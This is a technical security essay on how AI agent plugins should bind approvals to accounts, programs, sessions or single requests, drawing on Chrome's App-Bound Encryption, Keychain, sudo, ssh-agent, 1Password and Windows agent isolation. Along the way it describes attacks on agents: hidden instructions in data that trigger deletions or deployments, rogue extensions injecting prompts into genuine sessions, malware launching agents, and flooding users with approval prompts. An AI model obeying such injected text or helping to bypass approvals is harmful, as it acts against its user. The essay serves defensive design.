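A browser keeps users logged in with cookies, small pieces of data that it sends back to each website. Someone who copies a login cookie may be able to use the account without a password. Infostealers are malware that collects cookies and saved passwords.

Until July 2024, Chrome on Windows protected its cookies with DPAPI, so any infostealer running as the user could decrypt them. Chrome 127 introduced App-Bound Encryption, which adds a check on the program. Novick (2025), in *C4 Bomb*, explains how it works:

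1. Chrome's installer adds a helper called the elevation service. It runs as SYSTEM, a built-in Windows account with very high privileges.
2. When Chrome creates the key that protects its cookies, the service stores the key together with the path of the Chrome program. It encrypts both so that decrypting them requires first the SYSTEM account and then the user's account.
3. When Chrome next needs the key, it sends the encrypted data to the service, because Chrome runs as an ordinary user and can't remove the SYSTEM layer.
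4. The service removes both layers and compares the caller's path with the stored one.
5. If the paths match, the service returns the key, and Chrome decrypts the cookies.

The new check supplements the old one. The caller must have the same path and still run under the same user's account.

Google said that another application would no longer be able to decrypt the data by requesting decryption from Windows. Malware would have to gain system privileges or inject code into Chrome, and security software would be more likely to detect either. Google also said that malware running with administrator rights could get around the design. Companies that don't let staff run downloaded files as administrators would therefore benefit most. The encryption was tied to one machine, so it didn't work for people whose Chrome profiles moved between computers.

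### How malware authors adapted

The first workarounds appeared within about two months. Elastic Security Labs' *Katz and Mouse Game* found one in the infostealers Stealc and Vidar around 20 September 2024. MetaStealer, Phemedrone and XenoStealer had workarounds by the end of the month, and Lumma had one in mid-October.

Some of these programs gained SYSTEM privileges and requested the key from the elevation service. XenoStealer put its code inside Chrome, so its requests to the service came from an approved caller. Others waited for Chrome to decrypt the cookies and then read them from its memory. Phemedrone used Chrome's remote debugging feature, which lets developers control the browser from another program, to make Chrome return the cookies.

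An administrator can also turn App-Bound Encryption off for everyone on the computer. McCammon and Lambert found samples of one infostealer that seemed to try this (*Stealers evolve to bypass Google Chrome's new app-bound encryption*).

The protection still had some effect. *Changes to remote debugging switches to improve security* (Harris, 2025) reports that Google saw a substantial fall in this kind of account hijacking, then more attacks through remote debugging. Google gave no figures and was judging its own product, but Elastic also found that the change had pushed malware towards behaviour that was easier to detect.

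Google responded in Chrome 136 by disabling remote debugging for the browser's normal data folder. Developers can still use the feature with a separate folder, which has a different encryption key and so doesn't expose the user's usual logins.

Novick, a researcher at the security company CyberArk, found two further weaknesses that an ordinary program could exploit. The first was that Chrome's installer registered the elevation service for the whole machine, but Windows gave priority to a registration made by one user. A hostile program could use this to divert Chrome from the real service, and Chrome would then go back to user-bound encryption. The user lost their existing cookies, so the attacker had to wait for new ones.

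The second weakness was in the elevation service. The stored path was inside the encrypted data, so the service had to decrypt the data before it could check the caller. A program could send altered data and learn enough from the resulting errors to remove the SYSTEM layer of encryption in about 16 hours. Ordinary programs could therefore use the service, which Google had added to keep them away from Chrome's key, as a confused deputy with SYSTEM privileges. The attack also worked on other data that Windows had encrypted for the SYSTEM account.

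Google accepted the report in February 2025, and by June it had a partial fix that was off by default. Microsoft decided the issue did not meet its criteria for a security fix because the attack was hard to carry out.

### Where App-Bound Encryption stands in late 2026

In March 2026, an infostealer called VoidStealer appeared with another workaround. Kaspersky's *New VoidStealer Trojan bypasses Chrome’s stored data protection* explains that it attaches to Chrome as a debugger, a tool for pausing and inspecting a running program, and takes the key while it is unencrypted in Chrome's memory. Unlike most earlier methods, this needs neither administrator rights nor code injection, according to CSO Online's *Chrome ABE bypass discovered* (2026). The two obstacles Google described in 2024 therefore no longer applied to every attack.

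By October, infostealers were also collecting agents' credentials. In *Warden Stealer*, Krejsa and Rubín describe malware that criminals had advertised since August and that was already among the most common infostealers on the computers their company protects. The malware has its own way around App-Bound Encryption, and its developers announced in late September that it also collects tokens from AI coding agents. An agent's local files may contain login tokens, passwords for MCP servers and past conversations. If they are ordinary files, they have only user-bound protection, so the malware can read them without a workaround.

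Google has since focused more on making stolen cookies useless. Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger (2026), in *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials*, concede that there is "no reliable way to prevent cookie exfiltration using software alone". Their alternative stores a private key in the computer's security hardware. A participating website issues short-lived cookies and renews them only if Chrome proves that it still has access to the key. An attacker who copies a cookie to another computer can use it only until it expires.

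The feature reached Windows users in Chrome 146. By late May it was on by default for people who use Google's business software, according to Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026). Google reports significantly less session theft where the feature is in use, but again gives no figures. Malware that stays on the victim's computer can still act through the logged-in browser, because the key is on that computer too.

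App-Bound Encryption has made theft harder to carry out and easier to detect, as Google intended, but plugin developers cannot rely on it to keep out capable malware.

### Apple's Keychain

Google compared App-Bound Encryption with Keychain, which macOS uses to store passwords and keys. According to a comment in Apple's *SecAccess.h*, part of Keychain's source code, Keychain ties approval to the program. Each item can have a list of trusted applications that may use it without a confirmation dialog. If the developer doesn't supply a list, only the application that created the item is trusted.

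Apple's two versions of the Keychain treat other programs differently. In *Login Keychain Access Autmation*, an Apple engineer explains that in the newer version, an application can't see items outside the groups it belongs to. In the older, file-based version, another developer's application can see the item, but macOS alerts the user when the application tries to use it.

| | Chrome on Windows | Apple's Keychain |
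|---|---|---|
| What checks the caller | A service that Chrome installs | The operating system |
| Main evidence of identity | The program's file path | The program's code signature |
| What happens to an unknown caller | The service refuses | macOS hides the item or alerts the user, depending on the version |

Signatures suit agents better than paths do, because they also work for programs in a home folder. The alert lets Alice approve a new tool that has good reason to use an old password, but malware can wait until she expects an alert and is likely to click "Allow".

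Alerts also cause trouble for background jobs. Open Radar's *Keychain prompts for permission to use private key*, a developer's bug report, describes how macOS 10.12 began to display a prompt when Apple's own signing tool used a key, even though the tool was on the key's list of allowed applications. On a build server, nobody may be there to answer the prompt. The report is old, but an agent plugin that needed fresh approval after an update would cause the same problem for Alice's 3 a.m. sales report.

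Interpreters are also a weak point when approval belongs to the program. HackTricks notes that if an item's rules allow any program signed by Apple, a general scripting tool may qualify, which would also give access to any script it runs.

The Keychain also can't control what an application does with a secret after receiving it. The Hacker News' *AmnesiaStealer Hijacks Chromium Sessions to Give Attackers Live Browser Control on macOS* (2026) describes Mac malware that lets attackers operate the victim's logged-in browser. An attacker who can do that has less need for the passwords in the Keychain.

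### Which attackers each approval stops

Program-bound approval should always include the account. Otherwise, Bob could run his own copy of an approved program and use the capabilities that Alice had approved for hers. The table applies both kinds of approval to the five attackers in the threat model and assumes that the program check also covers the account.

| Attacker | Does user-bound approval stop it? | Does program-bound approval stop it? |
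|---|---|---|
| Web page | No, if it can reach the plugin, because its requests come from the user's browser | Yes, unless the browser is an approved caller, in which case the plugin must also check the web origin |
| Another ordinary account | Yes | Yes |
| Restricted program | No, if its sandbox lets it connect | Yes for a sandboxed app, but the browser has to identify which extension is calling |
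| Unrestricted program | No | Only simple attacks, since it may inject code into an approved program or start one itself |
| Administrator | No | No |

Checking which program is making a request helps most against web pages and restricted programs, because they usually can't alter an approved program. Against an unrestricted program, the check blocks only the easiest attacks, so there it is mainly worth having if the plugin holds something the attacking program lacks, such as a cloud login.

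### The right program, acting for the wrong caller

The entries in the last column hold only if the approved program acts solely for its user. If it acts for anyone else, identifying the program correctly does not prevent misuse of the approval.

Before July 2024, an infostealer could decrypt Chrome's cookies itself, so Chrome was not its confused deputy, at least under Gallo's definition. App-Bound Encryption took that ability away from the infostealer but not from Chrome, which gave malware authors a reason to make Chrome decrypt the cookies for them. In the remote debugging attacks, the elevation service correctly identified its caller as the real Chrome, at the right path and under the right account. Chrome then gave the cookies to the program controlling it.

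Later attacks took over other browser capabilities. The security company SpecterOps controlled logged-in sessions in Chrome and Edge without exploiting a flaw in either browser, according to The Hacker News' *Chrome DevTools Technique Enables Authenticated Session Hijacking in Live Windows Browsers*. The attacker must already be running code on the computer. Leong (2026), in *Google Synced Passkeys Can Be Hijacked By Malware In New Attack*, reports that Palo Alto Networks' researchers found three ways for local malware to use passkeys without passing the usual fingerprint, face or PIN check. Passkeys are cryptographic logins that many sites now offer in place of passwords.

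Agents are harder to protect than browsers in this respect. Google could restrict remote debugging because most people never use it. But an agent's main purpose is to accept requests in ordinary language and act on them, so a hostile program can use the same feature that users rely on. The Nx malware started genuine agents, and the rogue extension in LayerX's test sent its prompts to Anthropic's genuine extension, so a signature check would have accepted both.

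The Chrome 136 fix suggests a partial answer. When another program controls the browser through remote debugging, Chrome no longer gives it access to the user's normal profile. A coding agent could similarly start with no saved approvals or logins whenever a program launches it with permission prompts switched off. Alice would then have to set up the database access her nightly job needs. Malware could still open the agent normally and imitate her typing, but it could no longer get all her approvals just by launching the agent with prompts off.

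## Should approval belong to a session or to a single request?

Even if a plugin identifies the right user and the right program, its developer has to decide how long an approval lasts. Alice may want her agent to query the sales database for today's report, but not next week or in a conversation about something else. Many products let her approve an action "for this session", while others can prompt her for every request.

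### A login, a connection or a task

"Session" can mean three different things, and an approval would cover something different in each case.

| Meaning | When it ends | Requests an approval would cover |
|---|---|---|
| A login (the logon session) | When the user logs out or the computer restarts | Those from any program running in that login |
| A connection between a client and a server | When either side closes it | Those on that connection, from any number of conversations |
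| An agent's task (the agent session) | When the conversation ends, though the user may resume it | Those the host application attributes to that task |

Approving a login is much like approving the user account, except that the approval ends when the login does. It would exclude a second login by the same person, but not a hostile program that Alice starts at her desk. It can also last for weeks, because locking the screen doesn't normally end the login.

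A protocol session is a poor basis for approval because users can't see when one starts or ends. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026) is the proposal that removed sessions from the Model Context Protocol. Client developers had never agreed on what a session was. ChatGPT created a new one for every tool call, most desktop apps and editors created one at launch, and web clients typically created one per page load. An approval that a server stored "for this session" would have expired after one call in ChatGPT, but in a desktop app it could have covered every conversation until the user closed the app.

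The old sessions will be around for a while, since servers that depend on them can stay on the earlier version of the protocol. But few servers depend on them. In an automated survey of 1,000 open-source MCP servers, 90% did not use the session identifier, and only 0.5% tied login data to it.

Tying approval to an agent's task comes closest to what Alice intends when she approves something for one report. But only the host application tracks where the task begins and ends, and whether a helper agent belongs to it. A service that ties approval to a task therefore has to trust the host application to label each request correctly.

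### Why a session label isn't proof of identity

A session identifier lets a server find the right history for a request, but any program that obtains a copy can send it too. The Model Context Protocol's guidance from before the July revision describes two ways to misuse a copy. In the first, the attacker sends tool calls with the victim's identifier, and a server that checks only the identifier carries them out as if the victim had sent them. In the second, several servers share a message queue. The attacker sends one server a message with the victim's identifier, and another server delivers it to the victim's client, which may act on it.

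The guidance states that servers "MUST NOT use sessions for authentication." They must verify every request and generate unpredictable session identifiers. They should also store each session identifier with a user identifier from the caller's verified token, so that a copied session identifier fails when a different user presents it. According to Alexander, the session manager in the protocol's official Python kit lacked this check, so anyone with a valid login could take over another person's session if they had its identifier.

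Servers now use handles instead, such as a number for a shopping cart or an open browser. The model passes these along as ordinary text, so they end up in chat logs and in the prompts of helper agents. Alexander compares them to the identifiers in Google Docs addresses, which are safe to expose because Google checks who is opening the document. A local server without authentication has no identity to check, so its handles act as bearer tokens. Alexander recommends making them long and random, with a limited lifetime. Even then, other programs running under the user's account can usually read the handles if the host application saves transcripts as ordinary files.

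OpenClaw applies the same rule to its own session key, which it calls a "routing selector, not an authorization token". Bearer tokens do grant access, so a program with a copy can join the session as if it were the original client. Tying a session to a user keeps Bob from using Alice's session identifier under his own login. It does much less against malware in Alice's account, which may be able to copy both her token and the identifier. The malware's requests would then match the correct user and session.

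### How older tools remember an approval

Developers of command-line tools faced this choice long before AI agents existed. For example, sudo lets a permitted user run commands as another account, usually the administrator. According to its manual page, *sudoers_timestamp(5)*, a user who enters a correct password doesn't have to enter it again for five minutes by default, and sudo keeps a separate record for each terminal. Each use restarts the five minutes, so a script that calls sudo often enough can keep the approval from expiring.

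Recognising the same terminal proved difficult. The earliest versions of sudo kept one record per user. Developers later added the terminal's name, then details of the device, then the terminal session's number, and finally the session's start time. Without the start time, a later session might reuse a record left by a user who had logged out. A plugin that identifies an agent's task only by a name or number could have the same problem.

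Agents often run commands without a terminal. Sudo then ties an approval to the parent process instead, as Todd Miller (2018) confirmed for one of its settings in *sudo changeset 11171:26c527166a0c*. Whether the approval carries over to the agent's next command depends on whether the same process launches both.

ssh-agent, which is not an AI agent, holds the private keys a user needs to log in to other computers, and programs ask it for signatures through a socket file. By default it keeps a key indefinitely. According to its manual page, *ssh-agent(1)*, the socket is accessible only to the current user but is "easily abused by root or ...". A user can set an expiry time for a key or have ssh-agent ask for confirmation before each use (OpenBSD, *ssh-add*).

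The confirmation option is the clearest early example of per-request approval, but the OpenSSH developer Damien Miller wrote in *SSH agent restriction* (2022) that people seldom used it and that attackers could trick users into confirming. The pop-up couldn't show which server the key was about to unlock or where the request had come from. An attacker who knew when the user normally connected to servers could make a request then, and the pop-up would look routine.

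In the password manager 1Password's command-line tool, one approval covers multiple requests, but only for one account and from one terminal window. The user usually approves with a fingerprint. The approval expires after 10 minutes without use, after 12 hours even if in use, or when 1Password locks. On macOS and Linux, the session identifier combines the terminal and a start time, and 1Password doesn't treat it as a secret. The app separately checks that the genuine command-line tool is connecting, so a different program can't gain access just by sending the identifier of Alice's terminal.

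After that approval, 1Password lets any command in the same terminal window use the account, including commands from a different plugin, so it advises users to be careful about what they run there. Nous Research's *1Password CLI*, a set of instructions for its Hermes agent, calls for a program that keeps one terminal open so that the approval persists between the agent's commands. An approval designed for a person at a keyboard then covers whatever the agent runs in that terminal for up to 12 hours.

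A newer product, 1Password for Claude, ties approval to an agent's task. 1Password checks the Claude desktop app's code signature, then creates separate cryptographic keys for each agent session. When Claude needs to sign in to a website, the user chooses which saved logins to release, and 1Password fills them in without showing Claude the passwords. The release expires when the session ends or after nine hours, whichever comes first.

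| Tool | What the approval covers | How long it lasts | What another program in the same session can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| sudo, by default | One user in one terminal | Five minutes after the last use | Run any command that the user may run through sudo, without the password |
| ssh-agent, by default | The whole user account | Until the user removes the key or ssh-agent stops | Use the key on any server that accepts it |
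| ssh-agent with confirmation | One use of one key | One use | Trigger a prompt that the user may accept by mistake |
| 1Password's command-line tool | One 1Password account in one terminal | 10 minutes without use, 12 hours at most | Read secrets from that account |
| 1Password for Claude | Selected logins in one agent session | The session, nine hours at most | Sign in with the selected logins, if it can get Claude to act for it |

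The last row matters most for agent plugins. 1Password's keys stop an unrelated extension from pretending to be an approved agent session, but not necessarily an extension like LayerX's, which put its own prompts into a genuine session. 1Password acknowledges that it relies on Claude's app to report its sessions accurately, that code running under the same user account could interfere, and that it can't control what the agent does after signing in.

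### Showing the user exactly what will happen

If each approval covers a single request, a hostile program can't reuse one the user gave earlier. It needs a new one, so the prompt must appear where the program can't click it.

LayerX's script could approve Claude's actions because it could reach the approval on the web page. 1Password instead uses the operating system's own prompts, which require a fingerprint, face or password. It treats everything the agent writes in a request as an unverified claim and displays it as plain text, so a request can't imitate 1Password's own buttons. But on macOS, an application with accessibility permissions, which let it operate other programs, may still be able to get around the prompt for 1Password's command-line tool.

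The prompt must also describe the action in terms the user can judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 31 of them, the prompt showed a command but not what the command would do to the files. A short command that runs a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any commands.

A program could also change that script after the user approves the command. OpenClaw's approvals cover the exact request and, where possible, the local files it names, but they don't account for every way an interpreter can load other code. If a hostile program can edit a file that the script loads, the approved command may run code the user never saw.

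*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tests designs that tie an approval to an action's exact effect and show that effect on a trusted display. With simulated users, these designs completed all 97 harmless tasks from a standard set, with an average of 0.75 prompts per task. But attackers could still flood the user with requests, which always succeeded against one type of simulated user when prompts were unlimited and succeeded 45% to 60% of the time when they were limited. Real people may do better or worse, but the results show that an accurate prompt can fail if an attacker can repeat it.

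### Proving that the caller holds a key

A service can also require each caller to sign its requests with a private key. Someone who copies an access token from a log then can't use it without the key, which never appears in the request. 1Password for Claude requires this signature on every call from an agent session.

This protects against theft of the token, but malware running under the user's account can copy a key kept in an ordinary file. Storing the key in security hardware prevents copying, though malware can still act through the genuine program. The same is true of Chrome's device-bound cookies.

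Gallo raises a different objection, that a signature proves which program sent a request but not why. In the earlier invoice inbox example, the agent could have signed the payment request correctly, but the signature wouldn't have shown the payment service that a stranger's email prompted the request.

### Requiring authority to continue from the original request

Gallo's *Proof-of-Continuity*, published in July 2026, would have each step carry forward the authority of the request that caused it. Alice's request starts a chain of steps *s*₀, *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ. Her request selects some of her privileges, and this selection is the starting authority *C*₀:

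*C*₀ ⊆ Priv(Alice).

Each later step *s*ᵢ has its own authority *C*ᵢ. Moving to the next step is valid only if two conditions hold:

- **Proof of Relationship**, written PoR(*s*ᵢ, *s*ᵢ₊₁): evidence shows that the new step continues the previous one in the same chain.
- **No added authority**: *C*ᵢ₊₁ ⊆ *C*ᵢ, so a step may drop privileges but can't gain any.

The whole chain has Proof of Continuity if both conditions hold at every step:

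PoC(*s*₀, …, *s*ₙ) ⟺ for every *i* from 0 to *n* − 1, PoR(*s*ᵢ, *s*ᵢ₊₁) and *C*ᵢ₊₁ ⊆ *C*ᵢ.

It follows that *C*ₙ ⊆ *C*₀, so the last step can't do anything that the original request didn't authorise. Suppose Alice asks why last night's orders failed, and *C*₀ contains only permission to read the orders. One order contains a hidden instruction for the agent to delete the table. Even if the plugin's database login permits deletion, the system blocks it because *C*₀ doesn't include that permission.

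Gallo argues that no system can get this protection by checking only who holds a permission. A policy that ignores the chain of steps leading to an event must give the same answer whenever the operation and resource are the same. It needs some information about those steps to allow a deletion that Alice requested but refuse the same deletion when a stranger's text caused it. This is why one-time numbers and timestamps help, according to Gallo, since they tie a permission to a particular occasion.

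A system therefore can't combine checks that ignore *ℓ*, deputies with their own authority, and complete protection from confused-deputy attacks. Plugins need their own logins to be useful, so Gallo gives up checks that ignore *ℓ*.

The same argument explains why session approval is weak. A session identifier carries only enough information about *ℓ* to separate Monday's task from Tuesday's. A policy that uses nothing else about the chain must treat two identical actions in one task alike, even if Alice asked for one and a web page caused the other.

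### What the continuity proposal leaves open

Gallo proves that confused-deputy attacks are impossible in any valid chain, but the proof assumes that nobody can forge the evidence linking the steps. Gallo leaves it to others to construct that evidence.

OpenSSH shows how hard this can be. Since version 8.9, a user can restrict a key to certain destinations, and when ssh-agent access passes through several computers, each one can only reduce the set of usable keys. Damien Miller explains that an attacker can't fake the final destination, because the signature covers that server's key. The path is less trustworthy, because an attacker who controls a computer along the way can pass the access to another machine without reporting it, though only for destinations the user permitted. The restrictions also work only for logins, because ssh-agent has to be able to parse what it signs, and an agent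 plugin handles far more kinds of action.

On a compromised computer, the larger gap is that Gallo's model doesn't cover an attacker who compromises how the first authority is granted. The Nx malware started agents under its victims' accounts. If a continuity system had accepted those launches as user requests, every later step could have been a valid continuation. The proposal therefore still needs a reliable way to confirm that a request came from Alice.

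Gallo also acknowledges that a plugin under an attacker's influence could treat a harmful action as its own housekeeping and start a new chain with its own authority. The model doesn't yet cover tasks that split into parallel branches and rejoin, which is common when an agent uses several helpers. It also leaves open whether withdrawing an approval stops work already under way.

Someone also has to translate a plain-language request into the permissions in *C*₀. "Sort out my inbox" could reasonably include permission to read, delete and send messages. Hidden text in one message could then get the agent to forward another without going beyond *C*₀. The proposal works best for narrow tasks, where the host application can work out the necessary permissions before the agent reads anything from a stranger.

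### The cost of asking too often

Prompting users more often doesn't always mean they consent to what they approve. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) surveyed 16 people before a user study. Three said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers 290 incidents. User review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had turned on automatic approval, in some cases to avoid hundreds of prompts in a single session.

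*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish, so developers shouldn't read it as growing trust. Refusing can also be tiring, because agents then look for another way to do the task, which may produce another approval prompt.

Narrower standing approvals can reduce the burden of approving each request. *Options, Not Clicks* tested a system called ConLeash, which reuses an approval only for similar actions within a stated boundary, such as one folder. Participants chose this kind of "Always Allow" 3.5 times as often as the ordinary kind, which covers everything a tool can do. ConLeash allowed 41.9% of tool calls without a new prompt. The study was small. A boundary on actions also doesn't identify the caller, so a hostile program could still make requests inside it.

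Sandboxes can remove even more prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure of 84% fewer prompts when Claude Code automatically approves actions inside a sandbox. It also describes products that have the user approve a whole plan instead of each step. Both approaches leave users more attention for important decisions. But a sandbox protects only what its owner configured it to protect, and a plan may not specify every file or recipient.

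For most plugins, it is reasonable to approve frequent, easily undone actions once per agent task, provided the approval covers only the files or accounts the task needs. Separate prompts are best kept for the rare, hard-to-reverse actions that also justify approval on a second device. An attacker who gets into the session could then still misuse the routine permissions, but the user would have a chance to stop the worst actions.

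### When nobody is there to answer

Both kinds of approval work badly for background tasks. In the forum post *request*, wiredhost complained that an editor plugin checked a code repository every 10 minutes and 1Password kept asking whether to allow it. 1Password's SSH agent can remember an approval for one application and everything that application starts, so approving an editor may also approve its other plugins. The user can instead approve every program in the account, which ends the prompts but gives malware the same access.

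Alice's 3 a.m. sales report is harder still, because if she approved database access at 5 p.m. with a nine-hour limit, the approval would have expired, and a per-request prompt would go unanswered until morning. 1Password's command-line tool also accepts a service account token, which needs no prompt. But this is a bearer token, so any program that copies it can use it at any hour.

Alice could instead approve the job when she schedules it, for one fixed query and one recipient. Gallo's model allows this because a later step doesn't have to exist when the earlier one finishes. The job would have only the authority she gave it, and changing the query or recipient would require new approval. The scheduler would have to keep the job's instructions and proof of approval where other programs in Alice's account can't alter or copy them, so an ordinary file in her home folder wouldn't be enough.

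## How do the choices compare on one shared machine?

Alice and Bob each have an ordinary account on a Windows 11 computer that their team uses as a build server. Alice has installed an agent plugin with four pre-approved capabilities. It may read her copy of a private repository, run the repository's tests, open a browser logged in to the team's websites, and deploy the finished program to a cloud account. The plugin runs under her account and listens on a loopback port, so other programs on the machine can try to use it.

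The plugin's developer could tie these approvals to Alice's account, to her host application running under that account, or to one agent session, which the plugin recognises by a secret identifier. A fourth design checks all three and the request itself. In that design, Alice approves repository reads and test runs once per task, but has to use her phone to confirm each visit to a logged-in site and each deployment.

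### Five attackers and four designs

The table shows how many of the four capabilities each attacker can use without further approval from Alice. The web page has two rows because it can either connect to the port or place instructions in text that the agent reads. The counts assume that the plugin correctly identifies the account and program behind each connection, and that only an administrator can alter the plugin or take logins from its memory. The assumption about memory makes a plugin that runs under Alice's own account look safer than it is.

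| Attacker | User account | Program | Session | All three plus the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web page, connecting directly | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Web page, through text the agent reads | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Program in Bob's account | 0 | 0 | 0, or 4 if the identifier leaks | 0 |
| Restricted program in Alice's account | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unrestricted program in Alice's account | 4 | 4 | 4 while a session is open | 2 while a session is open |
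| Administrator | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

When approval is tied to the user account, a page that connects directly to the plugin gets all four capabilities only if it is open in a browser running under Alice's account. If Bob opens the page in his own browser, the plugin refuses the connection because it comes from his account. The agent's browser is the most likely place for an attack, since it opens pages while Alice is doing something else.

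Program-bound approval stops the direct connection because the browser isn't the approved host application. It also stops a restricted program, such as a sandboxed build tool, unless the tool and the host application are both scripts run by the same interpreter and the plugin approves that interpreter. An unrestricted program can start the real host application and give it a task, as the Nx malware did, so it doesn't have to imitate the application.

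Session-bound approval depends on keeping the identifier secret. Build servers often keep logs that the whole team can read. If the plugin writes its identifier to one of these logs, Bob's programs can copy it. Checking the account as well would make the copy useless to him. An unrestricted program may find the identifier in Alice's files, but it can't use the identifier when no session is open, so closing sessions promptly helps.

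In the last column, the two remaining capabilities are reading the repository and running tests. An unrestricted program under Alice's account could already do both, so they give it no added authority. A hostile web page does gain access to the private code, which it didn't have before. Alice also gets a phone prompt for every deployment, including any at night, and an attacker can keep sending requests until she approves one by mistake.

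An administrator can bypass any check that runs on the machine. But if the cloud provider rather than the plugin required the phone confirmation, the administrator's count in the last column would fall to three.

Bob poses more risk than his row suggests. Suppose he can commit to the repository and adds a malicious test. When Alice's agent fetches the change and runs the tests, his code runs under her account as an unrestricted program. Every check passes because Alice did ask for a test run. None of the four designs prevents this, so something else has to limit what a test can access.

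### Giving the agent its own account

A malicious test can do this much damage because it inherits Alice's rights from the plugin. If the plugin runs under a separate account, it starts with only that account's rights. Alice or an administrator then has to grant it access to the repository and anything else it needs.

Microsoft has been building isolation for agents into Windows since October 2025. Its *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) introduced agent accounts, which are separate standard accounts, and the agent workspace, a contained environment with its own desktop. Microsoft said it had built the workspace on recognised security boundaries and would defend them under its usual criteria for security fixes.

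According to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), the workspace runs in its own logon session, so the agent can work alongside the user. The feature is off by default, and only an administrator can turn it on. It then applies to everyone on the computer, so Alice could not turn it on for herself without also turning it on for Bob.

In the first preview, agents could get read and write access to six of the user's folders, including Documents and Downloads, as soon as the feature was on. Later preview builds let the user choose, for each agent, whether to always allow access to these folders, ask every time, or never allow it. Agents can also access any folder that is open to all signed-in users. Teams often share build results in such folders, so Alice's agent might be able to read Bob's files there without a prompt.

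Windows also isolates MCP servers this way if developers package them for its on-device registry. Microsoft says an isolated server has no direct access to the user's files, settings, saved credentials or open windows. It can still use the internet and run programs under the agent's account. The server must be a packaged executable, so developers would have to repackage script-based plugins.

Windows grants file access to the host application, not to each server. If Alice lets the test runner read her Documents folder, the browser server that the same host application uses can read it too. An attacker who took control of the browser server could then read her documents.

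The agent workspace was still an experimental preview in December 2025, when Microsoft last updated that documentation. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (June 2026) announced a broader system, Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC). A developer lists the files and network destinations that an agent needs, and Windows enforces the list. One mode, session isolation, runs the agent under a separate account in its own logon session, at first without an interactive desktop.

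InfoQ's *Windows Platform Security and the Race to Secure AI Agents* (2026) reported that filtering of outgoing network traffic did not yet work in the June preview, and that Microsoft's documentation warned against treating the containment profiles as security boundaries yet.

Microsoft made MXC generally available in October, according to its announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*. Millward (2026) reported in *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* that companies would "soon" be able to manage MXC's process containers through Intune, Microsoft's device management service. Anyone who wants session isolation for a build server should check that it has left preview and that the June warnings no longer apply.

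### Which programs may command the agent's account?

Alice still needs a way to give the agent tasks. If any program under her account can do that, malware there can too. Attackers also have more reason to try this, because malware under her account can no longer take the cloud login from the plugin's memory. The separate account thus makes the agent more likely to become a confused deputy, much as App-Bound Encryption did with Chrome.

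In Microsoft's design, the host application passes requests between the user and the MCP servers, so a program that controls the host application can use every capability Alice has granted that application. Session isolation protects the agent's side, since Microsoft says it reduces the risk of fake windows, injected input and data leaks between sessions. But if Alice types her instructions into a chat window on her own desktop, malware on that desktop may be able to type there too.

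Separate accounts also improve the records. Windows attributes everything in the container to the agent's identity, so an investigator can distinguish the agent's actions from Alice's. But the investigator still can't tell from the log whether Alice or a hostile program gave the agent its instructions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* cites a 2026 survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments.

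Under Microsoft's principles for agents, administrators should have no special access to another user's agent. Alice can't rely on this goal to protect her from an administrator who controls the kernel.

### Containers and virtual machines

An agent with a separate account still shares a good deal with the rest of the machine. Other forms of isolation reduce this sharing, but they may take more resources to run or make the agent's work harder.

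| Isolation | What the agent still shares | Possible use on the build server |
|---|---|---|
| Separate account | The kernel, loopback ports, and programs and folders open to all users | The agent itself |
| Process container | The user's environment, except files and network destinations outside the policy | Short runs of generated code |
| Linux container | The kernel it runs on, but usually not files or the loopback network | Tests of Linux software |
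| Virtual machine | The hardware and the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines | Tests that people outside the team can change |
| Cloud PC | Nothing local except the connection through which Alice commands it | An agent that needs no local files |

Microsoft recommends process isolation for coding agents because it is fast and lightweight. GitHub's Copilot CLI uses it to contain code that the model generates, and OpenClaw's gateway can run on Windows with MXC. In June, Linux containers and lightweight virtual machines were still on the roadmap. Microsoft argues that language models are getting better at escaping sandboxes and that a virtual machine's hypervisor makes escape harder.

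Another arrangement leaves the agent in the user's session and puts only its tool calls in containers. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes this for coding agents. On the build server, this arrangement would contain Bob's malicious test, as long as the container held none of Alice's logins. But an unrestricted program running under Alice's account could still change the agent's settings or give it tasks.

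A container also can't make a powerful login safe. *Microsoft Execution Containers* gives the example of a coding agent that may change a website's code but may only read the production server's configuration. The container would block a direct edit to the configuration, but if the agent could also deploy, it could publish harmful code through the normal release process.

The tests should therefore run in a fresh container or virtual machine that has no logins and can't connect to the plugin. A program outside that environment can then allow or block each deployment.

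### Who delegates to whom?

That program needs to identify whose authority each request uses. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 earlier sources, arranges the parties in five layers. On the build server, these are Alice, the team that operates the machine and sets its policies, the main agent, any helper agents, and the tools. Authority starts with Alice and should narrow as it passes down. A helper that summarises failed tests, for example, shouldn't receive permission to deploy.

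The agent has permission to read the repository, which includes text that Bob wrote. If one of his comments causes the agent to deploy, the request carries Alice's authority even though Bob prompted it. The review therefore recommends checking both the permission Alice delegated and the source of the text that led to the request.

The review describes three ways to delegate, which differ in who makes the final decision:

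- In agent-mediated delegation, the agent carries the permission to the tool. This is simple, but the most exposed to confused-deputy attacks.
- In owner-mediated delegation, a person or policy approves the action when it comes up.
- In server-mediated delegation, the tool's server, or a gateway in front of it, examines the permissions of both the agent and the user.

The review suggests combining the choices according to risk. Alice's agent could read the repository with a narrow token, while a server checked its test runs and browser use. Alice would approve deployments herself, since the review counts them as high-risk.

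The review's list of adversaries includes careless users, hostile web content and compromised helper agents, but not another program on the same computer. On the build server, a server-mediated check would also have to identify the calling program.

### A small broker that holds the logins

A broker is a small program that makes this check and keeps the logins to itself. It runs under its own account, so neither Alice's programs nor the agent can read its memory. A deployment would go through these steps:

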